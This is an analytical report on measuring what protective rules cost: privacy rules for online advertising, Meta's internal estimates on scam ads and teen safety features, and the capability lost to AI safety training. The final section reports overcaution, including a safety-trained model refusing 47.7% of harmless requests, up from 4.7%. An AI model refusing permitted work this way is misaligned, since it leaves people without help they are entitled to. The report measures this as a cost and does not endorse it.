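The two prices don't need to start at the same level. The central assumption, known as parallel trends, is that both would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the prices moved together before the rule. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven, because something else may have changed when the rule began.

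The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison group, which is false when there is displacement. Suppose the Android price rose only because advertisers moved money from iPhones to Android. Without the rule, the prices would have stayed at $1.20 and $1.00. The true iPhone loss is then 10 cents, half the estimate, and a website with equal numbers of iPhone and Android views has lost nothing overall.

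### Apple's cookie block on iPhones

Kircher and colleagues used this method to study Apple's cookie block, introduced in an iPhone software update on 16 September 2020. A company that manages advertising for websites gave them a random sample of 100,000 ad views from one Monday in each month between January 2020 and September 2021. After the block, the share of iPhone views with a cookie quickly fell to almost zero, while there was no similar drop on Android.

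The researchers compared iPhones with Android phones using American prices averaged by website and month, a total of 7,960 observations. The price of a view on an iPhone fell by 1.2% relative to a view on an Android phone. In the paper's graphs, the iPhone price drops below the Android price after the block and catches up around June 2021.

Advertisers who could no longer track people on their iPhones could still reach many of them on a Windows computer or in Chrome on a Mac. The price of desktop views rose by 3.7% relative to views in Safari on a Mac, where few readers had been trackable even before the block. This estimate uses only 675 observations, but a comparison with Android phones gives about 4%. The increase had also faded by the middle of 2021. It is evidence of the displacement that small experiments have trouble detecting. Weighted by their shares of all views, the two effects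 almost cancel out:

55% × (−1.2%) + 13% × 3.7% ≈ −0.2%.

Kircher and colleagues conclude that the block did not reduce revenue per view in the long run, but their evidence does not fully support that conclusion.

The regressions weight every website equally, regardless of readership. The graphs show a much larger fall than 1.2%, which the researchers attribute to big websites losing more than small ones. The 1.2% may therefore be right for a typical website but too low for all of them combined, and the same problem applies to the net figure of −0.2%. The estimates also depend on the scale used. When the researchers used the price itself instead of its logarithm, desktop views gained 0.072 in the data's disguised currency, in a sample where the average view cost 0.30. That would be a rise of about 24%, though desktop views may cost more than average, which would make the percentage smaller.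 The researchers do not report the same calculation for iPhones.

The recovery also looks incomplete, because iPhone views did not regain their price lead over Android views. They mostly sold for more before the block, but for about the same from June 2021. In the table above, the same pattern amounts to a 15% loss.

The data cover only ad space that was sold, so they can't show whether more space went unsold. After the block, ad networks that pay very little bought a larger share of iPhone ad views, and this had not reversed by the end of the study. These networks fill space that nobody else wants, so their larger share suggests that demand for iPhone views was still weak.

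Android phones may not be a reliable comparison either, because advertisers may have moved money to them from iPhones. Kircher and colleagues argue that this would not have happened, since Android owners attract different advertisers, such as sellers of personal loans rather than luxury cars. But *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) cites press reports that many marketing companies moved their budgets from iPhones to Android after April 2021, when Apple also began requiring iPhone apps to ask for permission to track. Such a move would hide part of the recovery on iPhones, while money moving from iPhone apps to iPhone websites would exaggerate it.

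The websites were blogs about subjects such as food and parenting, and a professional company sold their ads. The researchers expect news websites to lose more revenue.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Researchers have studied App Tracking Transparency, the prompt Apple introduced in April 2021, more than the cookie block, but much of their work does not measure publishers' revenue directly. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) estimated in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* that the prompt cut app publishers' advertising revenue from American iPhone users by 21%. They used records from a company that buys mobile ad space for advertisers, and Koschella runs a company in this business.

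The share of American ad views on Apple devices that advertisers could track fell from 74% on 1 April 2021 to 17% a year later. In February 2022, a trackable view sold for 51% more than an untrackable one. If an untrackable view costs 1, the average price fell from

0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26 × 1 = 1.38

to

0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83 × 1 = 1.09,

a drop of 21%. Across 19 countries, the average loss was about 15%.

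This calculation assumes that the price of an untrackable view stayed the same. If advertisers had kept their total spending on iPhone apps constant, the average price would not have changed, but the calculation would still give a loss of 21%. Because the prices come from a single month, the calculation also can't show whether revenue later recovered. It is more like the short experiments described earlier than a comparison of revenue before and after the prompt.

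If developers had permanently lost a fifth of their advertising revenue, some of them would probably have stopped making apps. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* by comparing Apple's app store with Google's over 18 months. The number of new apps on Apple's store fell by about 16% relative to Google's, but the drop was sharpest right after the prompt was introduced, and the number recovered within weeks. Departures rose by about 7%. The share of apps that developers updated in a given period, which averaged 6.8%, fell by 0.7 percentage points.

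Cheyre and colleagues treat an effect as economically trivial if it is smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies. The fall in new apps was 0.38 standard deviations, which is above this threshold. The fall in updates was far below it but still amounted to about a tenth of the average update rate, so the threshold may be too high. They had no data on advertising revenue or profits. Keeping an app in the store costs little, so a developer can lose a lot of money without removing it.

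The economist Reinhold Kesler followed the same apps for four years after Apple introduced its tracking prompt, according to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads*. About 44% had left Apple's store by March 2025, but the prompt may have had little to do with it, because in 2022 Apple adopted a policy of removing inactive apps. Among surviving apps, the share that charged for downloads rose only from 10.92% to 11.67% in the first two years.

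Some of the largest reported losses fell on advertisers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) found that the online shops most dependent on advertising with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to less dependent shops. The estimate varied with the method, and small shops bore most of the loss. An earlier version of the paper gave a single figure of 37%.

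These are differences between shops, so they may overstate the loss to shops as a whole. If a customer no longer sees one shop's advertisement and buys from another shop instead, the second shop gains the sale that the first one loses. But a study that covered only publishers would miss these losses.

### The EU's data protection law

Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, publishers' groups warned that it would reduce the supply of free content. In *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) followed 909 European and American news and media websites until November 2019. They counted the new pages each site published and recorded its tracking cookies by visiting it repeatedly from both European and American internet addresses.

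The study found that the privacy rules had no significant effect on how much new content European websites published or how much people engaged with it on social media. European websites were no more likely than American ones to close. The only measurable harm was a small fall in page views per visitor.

Tracking on European websites fell at first but rose again several months later. The websites that cut tracking most, and for longest, had few European visitors and so had little to lose. Those that depended on European visitors either made no measurable change or adjusted their approach later, in some cases by claiming a "legitimate business interest" in the data instead of asking for consent.

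Lefrere and colleagues emphasize compliance more in the abstract of the version published in 2026. They write that European websites reduced tracking and added consent requests at higher rates than American ones, while maintaining their output. Both accounts could be true if the websites complied in part, but then the evidence shows only that they could afford partial compliance.

Wang, Jiang and Yang (2024) also studied the law's effect on advertising revenue. According to Kircher and colleagues, the study covered one American publisher for five weeks and found only a marginal difference. The publisher's consent rate hardly varied, so the result is little help in predicting what would happen if many readers refused consent.

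*Regulating Privacy Online* reports a larger effect. Adobe's website analytics recorded a 12% fall in both page views and revenue from European users across 1,084 online firms after the law took effect. The law may also have reduced what the analytics recorded, because they can miss purchases by customers who refuse tracking. The 12% fall in revenue could therefore include both lost sales and unrecorded ones.

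### Children's videos on YouTube

The clearest evidence of lasting harm comes from YouTube. In September 2019, YouTube settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In January 2020, it stopped showing personalised advertisements with videos made for children, anywhere in the world.

*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared children's channels with other channels in a sample of 5,066 popular American ones. By the end of 2020, the children's channels had released 18% fewer videos on average than they would have otherwise, and their views had fallen by 20%. A larger share of their videos reused old material. The researchers had no data on the channels' revenue, but some creators who tried switching off personalised advertising saw their ad prices fall by 60% to 90%.

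Kircher and Foerderer found a similar fall in output among 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries. They also found that less popular channels gained subscribers, whereas Johnson and his colleagues found that such channels lost proportionally more subscribers than popular ones. Johnson and his colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Kircher and Foerderer left out channels that shut down. Leaving out those channels can hide the worst losses. The iPhone study has a similar weakness, because it includes only websites that still appeared in the data at the end.

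The fall in output probably had other causes besides lost advertising revenue. YouTube also switched off personalised search and recommendations, comments and playlists for children's videos, which could have reduced views even if ad prices had stayed the same. Some creators switched to videos for a general audience, and channels that had previously made both kinds reduced their share of children's videos by 36%. If viewers and advertisers moved to general-audience videos too, the comparison channels gained from the rule, and the estimates are too high. The pandemic, which began soon afterwards, may also have affected children's viewing differently from adults'.

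### Why some losses lasted

Kircher and colleagues suggest that losses last only when a rule leaves companies no other way to target people and no other users to track. The table shows how the main cases fit this explanation.

| Rule | Other ways to track | Where displaced money could go | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's cookie block | Available within months | The same websites' desktop readers | Prices fell, then at least partly recovered |
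| Apple's tracking prompt | Some remained | Android versions of the same apps | Supply of new apps recovered |
| EU data protection law | Many websites kept tracking | The same websites' visitors outside the EU | No detectable fall in content |
| Children's YouTube rule | Very few | Mostly other creators' videos | Output still lower in the first year |

The pattern is plausible, but the researchers measured different outcomes, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable. The online shops fit the pattern poorly, because the most exposed ones lost revenue even though the shops had other ways to advertise and moved some of their spending to Google. The evidence for small losses is also not fully independent, because Acquisti and Cheyre helped write the studies of the cookie block, the tracking prompt and the EU law. Kircher has helped write studies on both sides.

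A bigger problem is that the YouTube rule covered only children's videos, so advertisers could still target people who watched other videos. When a food blog's iPhone views lose value, the blog may recover some of the money through its desktop readers. A channel that makes only children's videos has no other views to sell. Even though the rule also binds other children's channels, such a channel resembles a company under a unilateral constraint, because its advertisers can move their spending to other videos.

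The YouTube case is therefore good evidence about businesses that a rule covers entirely when the rest of the market is exempt, but weaker evidence about a ban on all targeted advertising. Such a ban could hurt children's channels less than a narrower rule, because advertisers would have no targeted videos to move to, or more, if advertisers left online video altogether. None of these rules covered every user and every tracking method, so the prediction of lasting losses under a general ban remains untested.

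### When a low cost means little protection

Kircher and colleagues conclude that the industry had apparently found ways around Apple's restrictions, which may explain the recovery. After the cookie block, almost no iPhone views were eligible for personalised advertisements. From May 2021, nearly all of them were eligible again, and at about the same time their price caught up with Android's. Kircher and colleagues attribute this change to an identifier that publishers assign to their own readers, which Google built into its advertising system in March 2021.

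Readers may still have gained some privacy, because an identifier that works only on one publisher's sites reveals less than a cookie that follows a person across the web. But if prices recovered because targeting returned, the study did not measure how well websites can manage without it.

Companies sometimes break the rules. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2025), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, compared the privacy declarations of 852 apps with the data the apps sent to advertisers. About 40% shared a device's advertising identifier despite declaring that they did not. Sharing it raised their advertising revenue by an average of 10% on Apple's platform and 70% on Google's. A cost estimate that treated these apps as compliant would leave out the revenue they would lose by honoring their declarations.

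YouTube's restrictions could miss mislabelled children's videos, because YouTube relies partly on creators' labels to decide which videos to restrict. Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle allegations that it had failed to label children's videos correctly, according to Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement*.

As a rough guide, and leaving displacement aside,

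measured loss ≈ share of tracking that stopped × loss if all of it had stopped.

If a rule costs publishers 2% of their revenue but stops only a tenth of the tracking, the loss under full compliance could be about 20%. It could be higher, because companies have a reason to give up their least valuable tracking first. For example, the European websites that cut tracking the most had the fewest European visitors.

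A low cost does not prove evasion, however, because tracking may have been worth little to those publishers, or they may have recovered the money from other readers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure both tracking and revenue for the same companies over the same period. If revenue recovers while tracking stays low, the rule protects people at little cost to companies. If tracking recovers too, researchers can learn little from the estimate about what the rule would cost if companies obeyed it.

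Counting cookies misses some tracking, because companies can recognise people without them. Kraft and colleagues describe a study of 1,759 British iPhone apps, many of which could still collect enough device information for fingerprinting after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. A regulator that plans to enforce a rule strictly should therefore not base its cost estimate on a period when companies could easily get around it.

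## What internal documents and financial filings reveal

Large platforms often estimate what a protective measure would cost them before deciding whether to adopt it. Outsiders rarely see these estimates, but leaks and lawsuits made many of Meta's public in 2025 and 2026. For example, Meta's staff calculated that verifying the identity of every advertiser would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Almost none of the figures came with enough detail for outsiders to check them.

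### Revenue from scam advertising

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of articles based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024, Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue that year, or about $16 billion. It estimated that scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

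Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. He also said Meta had made the estimate to validate its planned spending on problems such as fraud. His objection is plausible, because staff who want such spending have a reason to define the problem broadly. Without the newer figure, nobody outside Meta can tell how much the objection changes the estimate.

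Even if the 10.1% figure is accurate, removing the advertisements would cost Meta less than that, because other advertisers would buy some of the space. Suppose a scammer bids $1.20 for a view in a second-price auction, and two honest shops bid $1.00 and 90 cents. The scammer wins and pays the second-highest bid, $1.00. If Meta bans the scammer, the first shop wins and pays 90 cents, so Meta loses only 10 cents rather than the full $1.00. The loss is larger where few honest advertisers are bidding. In the long run, Meta could even gain revenue from a ban if people click more often once they trust the advertisements.

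Meta also set a figure for how much revenue it was willing to lose. In the first half of 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote of "specific revenue guardrails" and noted that legitimate advertisements blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

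Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% over the whole of 2025. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that cut would be about $4.6 billion a year. This plan is hard to reconcile with a limit of 0.15% unless Meta expected legitimate advertising to grow or replace most of the lost income, or the limit was as loose as Stone says.

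Meta tested one measure, charging suspected fraudsters more to win an auction. It sold fewer scam advertisements but earned more from each. According to Stone, reports of scams fell in the tests, and total advertising revenue fell slightly. The measure probably cost Meta little partly because it still accepted scammers' advertisements at the higher price.

### The cost of verifying every advertiser

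Meta could have made it harder for scammers to return under new names by checking every advertiser's identity. According to the documents, introducing these checks would cost roughly $2 billion, and staff said blocking unverified advertisers could eventually reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Advertisers that Meta had not verified supplied about 45% of its advertising revenue that year. Even the upper estimate therefore assumes that Meta would keep about nine-tenths of that money, because most of these advertisers would pass the checks or others would buy the space.

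The $2 billion figure is harder to interpret. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so Meta must have assumed a much higher price, a very large number of accounts or substantial other costs. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process was too slow, regardless of price.

Stone said verified advertisers supplied 70% of revenue by December 2025, up from 55% in 2024. Meta has since expanded verification, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*. Revenue records from before and after each step would be better evidence of the cost than the original 4.8% figure, which was a forecast.

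Meta could measure the effect directly in Taiwan, which required large platforms to verify all advertisers (Carrier Management, 2025, reprinting one of the Reuters articles). Before the requirement, about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's own rules. Regulators threatened fines of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the requirement would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

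In Meta's tests, scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29% in the markets that required verification. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scams, but it had also built its own system for scanning advertisements and a website where people could report them, so the fall can't all be attributed to verification.

Meta recovered much of the lost revenue because its software showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries. This displacement makes the rule's cost look too low, because Meta counted its revenue from every country, including those that received the blocked advertisements. Displacement had the opposite effect in the cookie experiments, where it made the loss look too large. If a rule blocks $100 of advertising in Taiwan and $70 of it runs elsewhere, Meta loses $30. If every country had the same rule, that $70 of advertising would be blocked too,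 and Meta would lose up to $100, depending on how much of the space honest advertisers bought. The measured benefit to users is also misleading, because Meta's staff found that the harm moved abroad with the advertisements.

Regulators can also use the documents to work out how large a penalty must be to change a company's decision. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertising, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. According to one document, that amount almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. In Taiwan, where the threatened fines were larger than the profits, Meta made the same kind of calculation and complied.

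### Tests of safety features for teenagers

Other internal estimates have come out through lawsuits over the effects of social media on young people. There are thousands of these suits, and in one, a Los Angeles court awarded $6 million to a woman who testified that she had become addicted as a child, according to Education Week (2026). In *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), lawyers for six American school districts quote Meta documents on how several safety features would affect the company's business.

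| Feature | Meta's internal estimate | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the number of likes by default | Advertising revenue −1%, time spent −0.29% | Dropped the plan in 2020, offered an optional setting in 2021 |
| Making teenagers' accounts private by default | 1.5 million fewer monthly teenage users a year; 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years | Declined in 2020, began with new users under 16 in 2021, covered all teenagers by the end of 2024 |
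| Reminding users to take a break | No effect on time spent or revenue if users had to switch it on | Launched it as an optional setting |

Meta's researchers had found that hiding likes made people less likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The 1% fall in revenue is one of the few published figures for how such a feature affects revenue, but the brief does not give a margin of error, the length of the test or which revenue the percentage refers to. Revenue fell more than three times as much as time spent in percentage terms, so time spent would have been a poor guide to the cost. If Meta hid likes for only some users, the test could also have missed part of the effect, because any users who posted less without visible likes would have left less for everyone to look at, including the comparison group.

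The figures for private accounts are forecasts of use, which are hard to convert into money. Teenagers are only some of Meta's users, so losing 2.2% of them would at first reduce revenue by much less than 2.2%. But the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites documents about showing teenagers fewer advertisements to keep them engaged and increase revenue in the long run. The cost of losing a teenager might therefore not appear in Meta's financial results for years.

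Meta's break reminder appeared to cost the company nothing because so few people would use it. Meta expected more than 99% of teenagers to ignore it, and 0.45% of users adopted it. The team could not test a version that was on by default, because managers thought withdrawing it after launch would look bad. Meta therefore never estimated the cost of a reminder that most teenagers receive, which is the estimate a regulator would most want.

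Meta told the public that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has since acknowledged that the company did not disclose how few accounts had adopted the feature. SBS puts the figure at 1% or 2%. If 1% of teenagers turn on a reminder and 90% of them keep it, only 0.9% of teenagers still use it. Since 2024, Meta has applied stricter settings automatically through Teen Accounts, and it says that users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. Because these settings are now the default, Meta should be able to measure what protective defaults cost.

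The brief also says that Meta banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery in October 2019 and lifted the ban the following May, although most of the experts it consulted recommended prohibiting them. One reason for lifting it was that any restriction might reduce use "if people go elsewhere". If the same ban had covered TikTok and Snapchat, users would have had fewer places to go, and Meta would probably have lost less than from a ban it imposed alone.

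### How far to trust the documents

Meta made these estimates to guide its own decisions, so it had less reason to distort them than a company addressing a regulator. But teams inside a company have their own interests. When Meta considered private accounts in August 2020, its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching them. Only the growth team, which had produced the forecast of lost users, objected. The forecast may still be right, but an investigator should ask whether anyone else at Meta checked it.

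Leaked figures may also come from drafts that managers rejected, or rough estimates that the company later revised, as Stone says happened with the 10.1%. Someone has also selected which figures to disclose. Stone told Reuters that its documents gave a selective view, and he said the school districts' case relied on "cherry-picked quotes", according to Horwitz's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. When the districts filed their brief, the documents it quotes were not public, and Meta opposed releasing them.

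The brief describes one figure inconsistently, which is a reason for some caution. It says that private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. A few paragraphs later, it multiplies this number by 365 and calls the result unwanted interactions "between adults and minors", without explaining the change. Some of the 5.4 million may have been between teenagers.

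The courts have made it easier to check some of this material but have not confirmed the estimates. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to seal evidence cited in its order when a party's only reason was that the evidence was confidential or proprietary. It also allowed claims by 29 states against Meta to go to trial. In an earlier ruling, the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, it allowed claims by Breathitt County School District in Kentucky against Meta and three other companies to proceed. Both rulings leave disputed facts for trial.

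One of those disputes is about counterfactual revenue. The states want Meta to give up profits it made through the conduct they challenge. Their expert, Carl Saba, calculated the advertising profits associated with people who, as teenagers, used Meta's platforms for more than a set time each day, using thresholds from half an hour to five hours. Meta objected that he had not shown that these teenagers would have stayed off its platforms if it had behaved differently, or that more time meant more profit. The judge left these objections for trial.

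Meta's first objection is a good one. Suppose a teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram brings in $30 a year, and a safer design would have reduced this to two hours and $22. The design decision earned Meta $8, not $30. But Meta also has an interest in a low figure in this case. A company arguing against a proposed rule would want a high estimate of the same quantity, so a regulator could compare what a company says in the two settings.

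### What Meta told investors

In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's iPhone privacy changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Meta's revenue fell from $117.9 billion in 2021 to $116.6 billion in 2022, then rose to $134.9 billion in 2023 and $164.5 billion in 2024.

If Wehner was right, Meta's 2022 revenue would have been about $126.6 billion without Apple's changes, so they cost it about 8% of its revenue. If the changes cost nothing, revenue would have been the same $116.6 billion without them, and the fall from 2021 would be due to other causes, such as a strong dollar or competition from TikTok. The actual revenue is consistent with both possibilities. Comparing it with 2021 does not help much either, because Apple's tracking prompt had already been in place for eight months of that year.

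The later growth does not refute the estimate. If Meta would have earned $145 billion in 2023 without the prompt, it was still losing about $10 billion a year while its revenue grew by 16%. Meta may instead have found other ways to target and measure advertising, and the loss may have disappeared. An outsider would need Meta's method and data to tell which happened, but Wehner gave investors only a round number. His estimate covers one company's worldwide revenue, so it can't be compared directly with academic estimates of what app publishers lost.

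Meta's warnings about Europe are even harder to test. In April 2025, it said that changes to its advertising model under EU competition rules could significantly affect its European revenue as early as the third quarter. The warning depended on what the European Commission would require, and in October Meta was still warning that the Commission might impose further changes. Meta's total revenue in the third quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier, but that is no evidence of what further changes would cost, because they had not yet taken effect.

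Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so its public statements deserve some weight. But American law gives considerable protection to forecasts with suitable warnings, and investors are more likely to sue over bad news that a company hid than over a loss it warned of that never came. Companies therefore have good reason to mention many risks but little reason to quantify them. In its filings with the US securities regulator, Meta says that its work against illicit advertising reduces revenue and that the future effect "may be material". Its staff had written down figures ranging from 0.15% to 4.8% of revenue for different measures, but investors could not tell from the filing which was closer to what Meta expected.

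## Measuring what safety training and safeguards cost an AI model

Nobody can observe what a page view without a cookie would have earned with one. An AI model is easier to study because researchers can copy it, give safety training to only one copy, and ask both the same questions. Those who have done this report losses ranging from almost nothing to 71 points out of 100 on a single test. The results vary so much because the researchers started from different models, used different tests and training methods, and reached different levels of safety. They also measured performance rather than revenue.

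### Three taxes and a way to price one

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike defines a performance tax as a loss of ability compared with the same model before alignment. A development tax is what the developer spends on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align the base model well enough to release it.

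Leike's figures for development and delay are rough guesses about InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He puts the development tax at 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. The work took about nine months, and later models needed about three because OpenAI could reuse code and data. He doubts that the delay will keep shrinking, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

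A very high tax can be affordable if it applies to a small expense. Leike imagines AI systems doing the alignment research for each new model, using computing worth 1% of that model's development cost. A performance tax of 1,000% on those systems would raise this expense to only 11% of the development cost.

Leike measures lost performance by the extra computing the aligned model needs to get back to the original score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming tasks before safety training and 50 after, and automatic checks show which programs work. If the aligned model retries 20 of its 50 failures and half of the retries succeed, it is back to 60 after 120 attempts instead of 100, so the tax is 20%.

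Leike's examples use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model answers *n* times and keeps the best answer. A model that always needs best-of-2 to match the original has a tax of 100%. If a model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, it makes 90 + 40 = 130 attempts over 100 tasks, compared with the original model's 100, so its tax is 30%. Leike gets 40% because he multiplies 4 by 10%, which counts the first attempt at each of those tasks as extra, although the original model needed it too. Counting the same way in the best-of-2 example would give a tax of 200%.

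This measure works only if someone can tell which answer is best and if extra attempts help. More computing can't recover a fact the model has lost or get an answer from a model that always refuses.

### Baseline, tests and level of safety

Most researchers use a simpler measure, based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

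Δ = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training),

where Φ is the model's score. The tax is negative if the score improves. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use the same difference but count any improvement as zero, so their tax can never be negative.

The result depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its creators had built it from an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct. Huang and colleagues safety-trained it on one of two sets of 1,000 examples. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning, while the DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal.

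| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, no safety training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

SafeChain training lowered the reasoning model's score by about 7 points. The SafeChain version still scored more than 15 points above the ordinary model, so a company could describe the same result as a loss or a gain. The reasoning model is the better baseline because the gain came from the reasoning training, not the safety training.

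The choice of test can matter even more. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, gave safety training to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its score fell from 68.6 to 67.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but from 91.0 to 24.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model only had to pick an option on MMLU but had to write out a solution on GSM8K, so the training may have disrupted its writing more than its knowledge. A developer that published only the MMLU result would report almost no loss of capability.

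The tax also depends on how safe the model has to be. In the table, the version that almost never gave harmful answers lost more than four times as many points as the SafeChain version. The training examples also differed in style, so this gap can't be attributed to the level of safety alone. A larger loss in capability doesn't guarantee more safety either. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, the model lost 8 points on a science test and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

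Cai and colleagues try to account for this by dividing the ability lost by the safety gained. For Qwen2.5-7B, each point of safety gained comes with a loss of 0.86 points of ability if ability means the average of their four tests, but only 0.03 if it means MMLU alone. The ratio also treats every point of safety as equally hard to gain, which is unlikely. A regulator would do better to set the required level of safety first and then compare how much ability different methods lose in reaching it.

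### Early results

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the later training. People still preferred InstructGPT's answers by a wide margin. Leike reports that they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Judged by these preferences, the tax was strongly negative, though he notes that the comparison leaves out legitimate requests that a model refuses because of content restrictions.

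*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises another early study, by Bai and colleagues. Training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion on tests without worked examples. The feedback rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the larger models' gains may not have come from safety training, and may not mean that the tax disappears as models grow. The reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested had about 32 billion parameters and still lost ability when trained on safety examples alone.

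### How much depends on the training method

Huang and colleagues noticed that training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's science test score by only 1 point. A closely related model had written the SafeChain examples, so they suspected that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on those versions.

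Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the model's average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5, and its score on one mathematics test from 81.4 to 10.2. Training on the reworded examples lowered the average only to 48.7. Rewording thus reduced the loss from 39 points to 9, while lowering the average safety score from 99.5% to 96.3%. For another set of examples, rewording raised the reasoning score after training from 21.1 to 42.3 and left the safety score unchanged. Most of the DirectRefusal loss therefore came from how the examples were worded, and an estimate based on the original ones would greatly exaggerate the loss that safety requires.

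The baseline in this study may be too low. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4. The researchers limited each answer to 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and the reasoning model may often have reached that limit before finishing its answer.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues changed the training itself. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. Using a small sample of general tasks, their method, called gradient projection, estimates which directions of change would affect general ability, and removes those directions from each safety step. If g is the safety step and the columns of U are perpendicular directions that matter for general ability, the model takes the step

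g − U(Uᵀg).

The guarantee is only approximate, and covers only the abilities in the sample. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
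| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |

Projection nearly eliminated the loss in following instructions but slightly increased the loss in general knowledge. The paper's headline figure, an "average gain" that rises from 34.0% to 42.7%, averages the percentage changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety. About 7.5 points of the 8.8-point improvement come from SimpleQA alone, where the share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The individual scores are much more informative, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues also recommend relying on them.

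In one comparison, the method lowered the performance tax but raised the development tax, because training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. The experiment also measured only the tax from adding more safety training, not the full tax of making the model safe, because the starting model had already been through its developer's instruction training.

Sun, Liu and colleagues used a similar projection in *SAVeR²* and say that it effectively eliminates the tax. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. But the smaller model's refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Further training on harmless examples reduced the rate to 22.3% but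 lowered safety by about 3 points.

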